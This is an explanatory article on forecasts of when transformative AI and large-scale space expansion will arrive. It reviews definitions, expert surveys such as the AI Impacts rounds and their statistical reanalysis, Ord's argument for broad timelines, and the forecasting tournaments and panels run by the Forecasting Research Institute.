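# When Transformative Technology and Large-Scale Space Expansion Will Arrive: The Forecasts and the Case for Later Dates

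## What is being forecast, and what counts as a slow timeline

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will arrive and how large its effects will be. Most deal with modest questions, such as the price of solar panels next year, but a few try to date technologies that would remake the world. Most of the attention goes to artificial intelligence that matches or beats people in all areas, and to expansion into space on a scale where people or machines sustain themselves with the resources they find there. An estimate of the arrival date is called a timeline. Forecasters base timelines on surveys of experts, contests among people with good prediction records, the history of technology and economic growth, trends in computing and, for space, physics.

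The dates matter in practice because a government that expects such AI in three years should prepare differently from one that expects it in thirty. They also matter to a philosophical dispute over whether this century is the most influential there will ever be, because much of the case for that claim assumes that these technologies will arrive soon. People who expect them later than most forecasters do have "slow" or "long" timelines. The label is relative to other forecasts, so an expectation of human-level AI around 2040 was on the fast side in 2018 and is on the slow side in December 2026.

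### The events

Most discussion of AI timelines uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed threshold. Forecasters who want to be precise use other terms.

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at large. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set the threshold at a change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often expressed this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a different threshold: AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The world could easily reach these last two thresholds years apart.

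In the large recent surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Machines could meet that older definition while still failing at many tasks, whereas the date for the newer one depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

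Full automation of labour, another survey term, is the point when every occupation could be fully automated. The researchers who answered in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, although one would expect the two dates to be close because occupations are made of tasks. The survey definition requires only that the machines could be built, but Sarma and colleagues (language models drafted most of their text, and people then checked it) describe the event as requiring economic deployment too. A reader who relied on their description might mistake the 69-year gap for a measure of how slowly firms adopt new tools.

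Forecasts about remote work leave robots out. In 2023 three forecasters gave dates for AI able to replace 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. That could come well before HLMI, though the last few jobs may be hard to replace because the law may require a responsible human even where AI could do the work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a narrower milestone called the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

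The least ambitious space milestone is a permanent outpost, a continuously occupied base with rotating crews and supplies from Earth. The International Space Station has met that description in orbit since 2000, so the open forecasts concern the Moon and Mars. A self-sustaining settlement is a community that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. It would have to produce its own food, air, medicines, electronics and spare parts, and raise enough children to maintain its population. A self-growing industry is machinery that mines, refines and builds more machinery from local material, so that it can expand without a matching increase in shipments from Earth. It would not require people on site, so it could come before a settlement.

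Probes to other stars are spacecraft that reach another star system in a useful time. The two Voyager craft have left the bubble of solar wind around the Sun, but they will need tens of thousands of years to pass near another star. In the more ambitious proposals, a probe that arrives builds copies of itself and sends them on. Even a permanent outpost does not count as large-scale space expansion, because it grows only as fast as somebody on Earth pays for it.

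### Why different years may not be a disagreement

A forecast of AGI by 2030 is compatible with a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues split the arrival of an AI capability into three stages. First a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into products and workflows, and finally the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. AI researchers mostly forecast when the system will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the effects will appear. The gap between the two could be long, as American factories did not show gains across the sector until two to four decades after they began to adopt electric power. It could also be short if the AI is good enough to help deploy itself.

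Forecasts also differ in whether they date when advanced AI could be built or when it will be. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord complains that many forecasters date the moment when developers would be able to build it if nothing got in the way. He thinks deliberate restraint, such as a treaty, is enough by itself to create at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive by 2040. He prefers to forecast what will happen, partly because nobody can prove wrong a forecaster who says afterwards "well, we could have". Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, defends forecasting when advanced AI becomes feasible, because that date is the deadline for deciding whether to allow it. Both questions are reasonable, but one person can give an early date for Wiblin's and a late date for Ord's.

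Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered the same question about remote jobs and gave very different medians.

### Reading a forecast

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, giving the probability that the event happens in each year. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the probability that the event has happened reaches 50 per cent. The 80 per cent interval runs from the year by which that probability reaches 10 per cent to the year by which it reaches 90 per cent, leaving a 20 per cent chance that the event falls outside it.

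Probability curves for AI arrival dates rise steeply to a peak within some years, then fall slowly over a long stretch of later dates. This is partly because a future event cannot happen earlier than now but has no latest possible date. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and the research workforce slows the further out one projects, so the remaining probability spreads over more years.

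Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show how this affects summary numbers. Kokotajlo's curve is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, its mode was 2028, its median was 2030 and its 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that the event would have happened by the peak. A journalist could truthfully report both that 2028 was his most likely year and that he thought the event would probably not have happened by then. In the July interview Ord described a newer version, with a 10 per cent chance within nine months, a median still four years off and a 90 per cent chance within 14 years. If both versions are for the same event, the late tail had shortened by at least a decade while the median had hardly moved.

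Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, is broader. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or from about 2029 to about 2126. He also puts roughly 20 per cent on the next five years. These figures imply that his cumulative probability rises on average by about five points a year between 2029 and 2031, a little over four a year between 2031 and 2038, and less than half a point a year from then until 2126. The most likely single years are therefore near the start of the 2030s, even though he thinks there is about an even chance that transformative AI will arrive after 2038.

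### The argument for breadth

*Broad Timelines* mainly argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. AI specialists, economists and psychologists bring different kinds of knowledge to the question, and they still disagree even though they have changed their minds as evidence came in. If two experts are about equally well placed, each should expect the other to have the better picture half the time. Someone whose curve covers only a few years must therefore think that nearly all the peers with dates outside it are mistaken, and Ord sees no good grounds for such confidence. He suggests that a plain mixture of the three curves from 2023, which averages their heights year by year, would be a reasonable choice. He also points out that individual forecasts are already broad. In a 2023 summary by the research group Epoch AI, every leading estimate had an 80 per cent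 interval at least 50 years wide.

The most questionable step is the claim that the experts are "equally well placed". Staff at the leading AI companies see models and internal measurements that outsiders do not. If some experts have better evidence, the average should give them more weight, which may narrow the curve. This matters less if little of the disagreement comes from private evidence, and perhaps little of it does. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Company insiders also have a financial stake in the answer, which is a reason to give their views slightly less weight even where they know more.

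Wiblin also suspects that the AI Futures forecasters have put far more work into modelling fast outcomes than slow ones, so their long tails may reflect little more than an admission that it could take much longer. He is also unsure whether a late date in such a tail represents a technical obstacle or a war. These doubts weaken Ord's use of Kokotajlo's wide interval, but they don't change the disagreement between forecasters.

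Breadth is also separate from slowness. If every expert's forecast moved five years earlier, the average would too, and nothing in the argument would keep it at 2038. Ord has other reasons for that date, including doubts about whether AI can take over the harder parts of AI research.

The argument does affect planning. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. On his curve, an author therefore has a one in five chance of being too late, which reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. Writing it is often still worthwhile. He guesses that about half of the people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it. He also doesn't think uncertainty justifies picking a convenient date, just as a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't.

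### Priors, reference classes and the two views

The case for later dates relies on a few ideas from probability. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as likely it is if the claim is true as if it is false. If the prior is 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and that multiplier is 20, the odds become 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. The claim is still probably false despite the strong evidence, so the choice of prior can largely determine the conclusion.

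A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it is the usual source of a prior. To take made-up numbers, if five of a hundred inventions hailed as revolutionary had turned out to be so, the base rate would be 5 per cent. The hard part is choosing the reference class, which is the set of past cases to count. Hardly any inventions of the last two centuries changed the growth rate of the whole economy. But if advanced AI belongs instead with the appearance of new kinds of intelligent being, the obvious precedent is human beings, a single case with enormous consequences.

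Forecasters who take the outside view judge a case by the record of similar cases, while those who take the inside view judge it by its own details. Suppose a company announces that it will land a crew on Mars in six years. Forecasters taking the inside view would study the rocket, the budget and the schedule. Those taking the outside view would note that every earlier target date for a crewed landing has passed without one. The outside view protects people from trusting a plan just because it looks good, but those who rely on it will be slow to notice a case that really is different from earlier ones.

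### How "slow" has moved

Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the meaning of long timelines has changed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might come in 10 to 20 years, which was soon enough to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century. By 2025, many staunch defenders of long timelines were saying 10 to 20 years. Counted from 2018, that range is 2028 to 2038, and counted from 2025 it is 2035 to 2045, so a forecast of 2036 would have counted as short in 2018 and long in 2025.

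Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, as hopes faded that skill at mathematics and coding would carry over to messier work. Within weeks of his writing this, new coding models had shifted opinion back toward earlier dates.

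Forecasts published up to the summer of 2026 still vary widely. In the AI Futures Project's first update of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project shortened its forecasts slightly again in the next update. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said around the start of 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does. According to Wiblin, the long-time sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun now expect AI that could replicate a human worker in about ten years, or the mid-2030s. Ord forecasts transformative AI in 2038, and Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work in 2045.

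## Surveys of AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about when advanced AI will arrive. Most AI researchers have not spent years thinking about this question, as Kokotajlo, Ord and Hassabis have, but there are thousands of them and they know the technology firsthand.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early poll in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and a hundred of the most cited authors in the field. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines that could do most professions about as well as a typical human. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later online copy of their paper, gives overall medians of 2022, 2040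 and 2075. The median 50 per cent date was 2040 for the AGI conference group and 2048 or 2050 for the other three. People presumably go to AGI conferences because they think AGI is worth working on now, so the result depended partly on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. It also depended on how they summarised the answers. The mean 50 per cent date was 2081, four decades later than the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones.

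### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The results of the last round came out in September 2026. Her team invites every author it can reach from leading publication venues. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the team added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. For the latest round it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. About 10 per cent (2,052 people) replied. The team then removed those it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

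Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the method they used in 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

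Each respondent gives only three points, so the team estimates the person's probabilities for all other years by fitting a smooth curve. It uses the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 per cent, often with a long tail. For each respondent, software chooses the curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's own at the three points. The team then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. If three people's curves are at 90, 30 and 15 per cent in 2040, the pooled curve is at 45 per cent. The headline date is the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50 per cent.

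The form of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and their pooled 50 per cent date for HLMI was about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their pooled date was about 2057. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know which form produces more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight, which yields the published date of 2047.

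### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round. Each date in the table is the year in which the pooled curve reached 50 per cent.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

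Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2060 after small changes to their code, so they describe the shift from 2022 to 2023 as 13 years, not 12. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent put a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour 100 years away. That is a raw answer, with no fitting or pooling, so it does not belong in the same column.

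On these figures, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024, though the forecast date itself hardly moved in the first six years. All three changes in the date were towards earlier years. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way her forecast will move next, because if she could, she would move it now. Three changes are too few to prove much, but they suggest that researchers as a group were slow to take in how fast the field was moving.

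The large shift in 2023 is also odd because researchers brought forward the date at which machines could do everything by 13 years but hardly changed their dates for particular tasks. The team asks when AI will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. The dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and the dates for 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Perhaps researchers had changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which a short list may not capture. Or perhaps the answer about HLMI reflects a general impression of how AI is going, and ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, had changed that impression.

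### Two questions, half a century apart

In the latest figures, from December 2024, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, although the two dates should be close. The gap of 56 years is down from 69 years in 2023 and about a century in 2022. The surveys assigned the two questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of researcher.

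Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the team was still unsure after the latest round. They offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for occupations. But disruption would have to be very likely, or very long, to add half a century to the median. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the wording of the question.

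The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has only read an abstract definition. The most common category for the last occupation was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of science, health care and management. These respondents expected jobs like their own to be among the last automated, but mathematics has turned out to be one of the areas where AI advanced fastest.

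People arguing for slow timelines can cite 2098 and people arguing for fast ones can cite 2042, both correctly and from the same survey. The later date has some merit because the occupations question made respondents think about particular jobs before they answered. Those who favour the earlier date can argue that the later one reflects doubts about adoption, which the question was supposed to exclude. The earlier date also rested on more responses in 2023, when 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about labour. By now, however, even 2042 counts as a slow timeline.

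The earlier date, for HLMI, is also the one cited more often. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or for full automation of labour. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### What the statistics add

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts to find out how much of the headline result comes from the researchers' answers and how much from the processing. He examined the curve fitting, the pooling and the decision to report the two questions separately.

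The curve fitting mattered least, although some individual fits were poor. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three points, so in general the curve cannot pass through all of them. The team minimised squared gaps, which often produced a curve that matched two of the points and missed the third. One respondent thought there was a 90 per cent chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, making the odds hundreds of times higher. Adamczewski thinks more than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that go through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

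Pooling the forecasts is harder, because there is no obviously correct way to combine thousands of conflicting answers into one curve. Averaging the years people gave doesn't work, because a few enormous answers distort the mean. For a 10 per cent chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000 years. The survey team averaged probabilities instead, which avoids that problem but is insensitive to very confident people. If one person says 10 per cent and another says 1 per cent, the average is 5.5 per cent. If the second person says 0.1 per cent instead, a tenfold difference, the average only falls to 5.05 per cent.

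Adamczewski used the median probability in each year. If three researchers give probabilities of 90, 30 and 15 per cent for 2040, the median is 30 per cent and the mean is 45. If the same three give 100, 95 and 30 per cent for 2080, the median is 95 and the mean is 75. He found the same pattern in the real data, where the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median concentrates the probability in fewer years. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

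Neither method of pooling the forecasts for full automation of labour represents any particular respondent's view. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and for 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent. The pooled date of 2116 comes from averaging the forecasts of people who think full automation will almost certainly have happened by those years with the forecasts of people who think it almost certainly won't have.

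His third change was to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question and merge the answers with equal weight. The table lists the years when each curve reaches 20, 50 and 80 per cent. When he recalculated the results with the original method, he got 2110 for full automation of labour, compared with the published 2116.

| Curve for the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
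| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle column changes mostly because the two questions are merged. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps them apart, his method and the original one give very similar median years. So the choice between 2047 and 2073 depends much more on whether the two questions mean the same thing than on the statistical method. If the questions do mean the same thing, merging them is reasonable, just as the survey team already merges its two forms of date question. If many respondents read the occupations question as one about robots or adoption, 2073 is an average of forecasts for two different events. Adamczewski is only moderately confident about merging them.

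He would also drop the single year from any summary and say that the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20 per cent) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80 per cent) by 2103. Even that hides how much they disagree, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers do not seem to realise how widely their views vary. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot".

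### Who answers and who doesn't

Few of the people invited to take the survey responded, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the latest round. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary she posted online, objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods answers part of this criticism well. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents, typically $50, and sent reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions. Surveys with mailing lists of this size typically get a response rate of around 10 per cent. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something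 similar was the same, 5 per cent, among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI.

Most of these checks concern the answers about risk, though, not the dates. The useful evidence on dates comes from comparing the people who replied with those who did not. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. The exception was people with a first degree from Asia, who were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward by less than two years, even if they made up most of the people invited. The bigger worry is that those who replied may hold different opinions from those who did not in ways unrelated to nationality, gender or employer, which such comparisons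 cannot detect.

According to Portfolio, Grace's team also thinks that its survey probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues the team uses to draw up its list. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does, so including more of their staff would probably produce an earlier date. But Sarma and colleagues point out that people who choose careers in AI research may be more optimistic about the field than other well-informed people. Some newer panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, include industry leaders, economists and proven forecasters as well as scientists.

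The publication delay is a simpler problem. The latest answers were 21 months old when published and predate nearly all the AI results of 2025 and 2026.

### A question that has been settled

One task in the 2023 round was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2023. The pooled forecast was a 50% chance that AI would be able to do this within 27 years, or by about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

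On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which solves the problem by proving that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. An internal system found the proof, and the company released a version that a computer can check in the proof language Lean. Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* reports that the system used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that two independent groups confirmed it the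 next day.

The event came about 24 years before the survey's median and three years after researchers gave their answers. OpenAI's researchers helped by passing key ideas between teams of agents, and Alpöge guided Claude, but the survey's test was whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, and two have. The surveyed researchers had also expected AI to take 22 years, until about 2045, to do the easier task of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and AI has now done that too.

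The researchers overestimated the wait by a factor of nine for the task they thought hardest, in a subject close to their own. One early arrival doesn't refute a median, and it would be unfair to judge all 39 forecasts by the worst one. The Metaculus question *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring a system that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters, who were amateurs and semi-professionals, did somewhat better, with a median of December 2035 and about a quarter of the probability before 2030.

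It is less clear how much this should move the date for HLMI, because HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task. In 2023 researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to bring that closer unless the same systems speed up robotics research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. For these reasons, someone can accept the mathematical results and still expect HLMI to arrive late. But the survey is now much weaker evidence that AI won't be able to do difficult intellectual work until the 2040s.

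### Whether current methods are enough

People who argue for later dates often cite a different survey. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

The panel asked about method, so its results imply a date only with a further assumption about how long it takes to find new methods. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail might expect the missing idea next year or next century. What counts as a current approach also matters. If companies reach AGI by combining larger models with new training techniques, some respondents would say that scaling had worked and others that it had needed something new.

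A small survey from October 2026 shows that expecting AGI soon is compatible in practice with thinking it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and the Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, a total of 66 per cent. The two groups add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must belong to both. If none of these people think AGI already exists, they expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

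The sample is small, and Cybernews's definition covers only intellectual tasks, so its dates are not comparable with those for HLMI. But the sample does show that a researcher can doubt current methods and still have a very short timeline.

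## Panels of forecasters and economists, and how they have scored

It is hard to judge individual forecasters from Grace's surveys because the people who answer one round may not answer the next. Organisers of a forecasting panel repeatedly ask the same people the same questions and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues think this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

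Organisers also use panels to compare forecasters, usually specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for a year in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics in the near future, so a good record on them is weak evidence of skill at predicting dates decades away.

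### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It hoped to bring the two groups closer together, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither did much to persuade the other.

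Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions from many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn an old Atari game quickly. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the question.

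Superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on what the question counted as AGI. They saw a 20.5 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, they saw only a 13 per cent chance of cheap AI by 2070 that could fully replace human labour, or transform the world as much. They saw a 3.8 per cent chance that global growth would exceed 15 per cent in any year by then. Superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 at 1 per cent. Three months later, Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31 per cent. Samotsvety used a Turing-test definition, and ChatGPT had come out in between, but those differences probably don't explain all of the gap.

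One tournament team described its disagreement as one between the inside and outside views. Members who forecast early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had overlooked the difficulties.

The experts were an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters, and that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, a movement in which worry about AI is common. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. A tiring format may therefore partly explain the failure to persuade.

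### How the tournament forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI on all four of the AI tests it highlights. Three were benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which developers compare models. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across the four tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

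Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Superforecasters were closer on both questions because they were more cautious, which had made them less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

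Individual members of both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

### A panel that meets every month

The institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question its members every month until 2028. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

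Several questions use three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe them for a related study:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes.
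- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can match a person on cost and reliability, whether or not anybody uses it for that work. By late 2026, AI systems were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so their software ability is already close to the slow scenario for 2030, though robots are further behind.

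The institute's first summary of the panel's views on these scenarios said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who was sure that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that most of the rest would choose the moderate one, would answer 23 while thinking that the rapid scenario had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The answer equals a probability only if the panel will be nearly unanimous. The closest of the three scenarios could also still be a poor match to reality. In November 2025 the institute kept the number but reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. By then,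 people had already read the figure as the chance of something like AGI by 2030.

The April and May 2026 wave asked about timelines, and its questions were better worded. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave it 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

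The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it does not. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall probability reaches half in the late 2050s. A majority of the panel might also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived.

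LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can track how their views change. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, it asked them how large AI's effect would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2022 superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, and in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the figures don't show a 17-year reversal, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect later dates than experts do.

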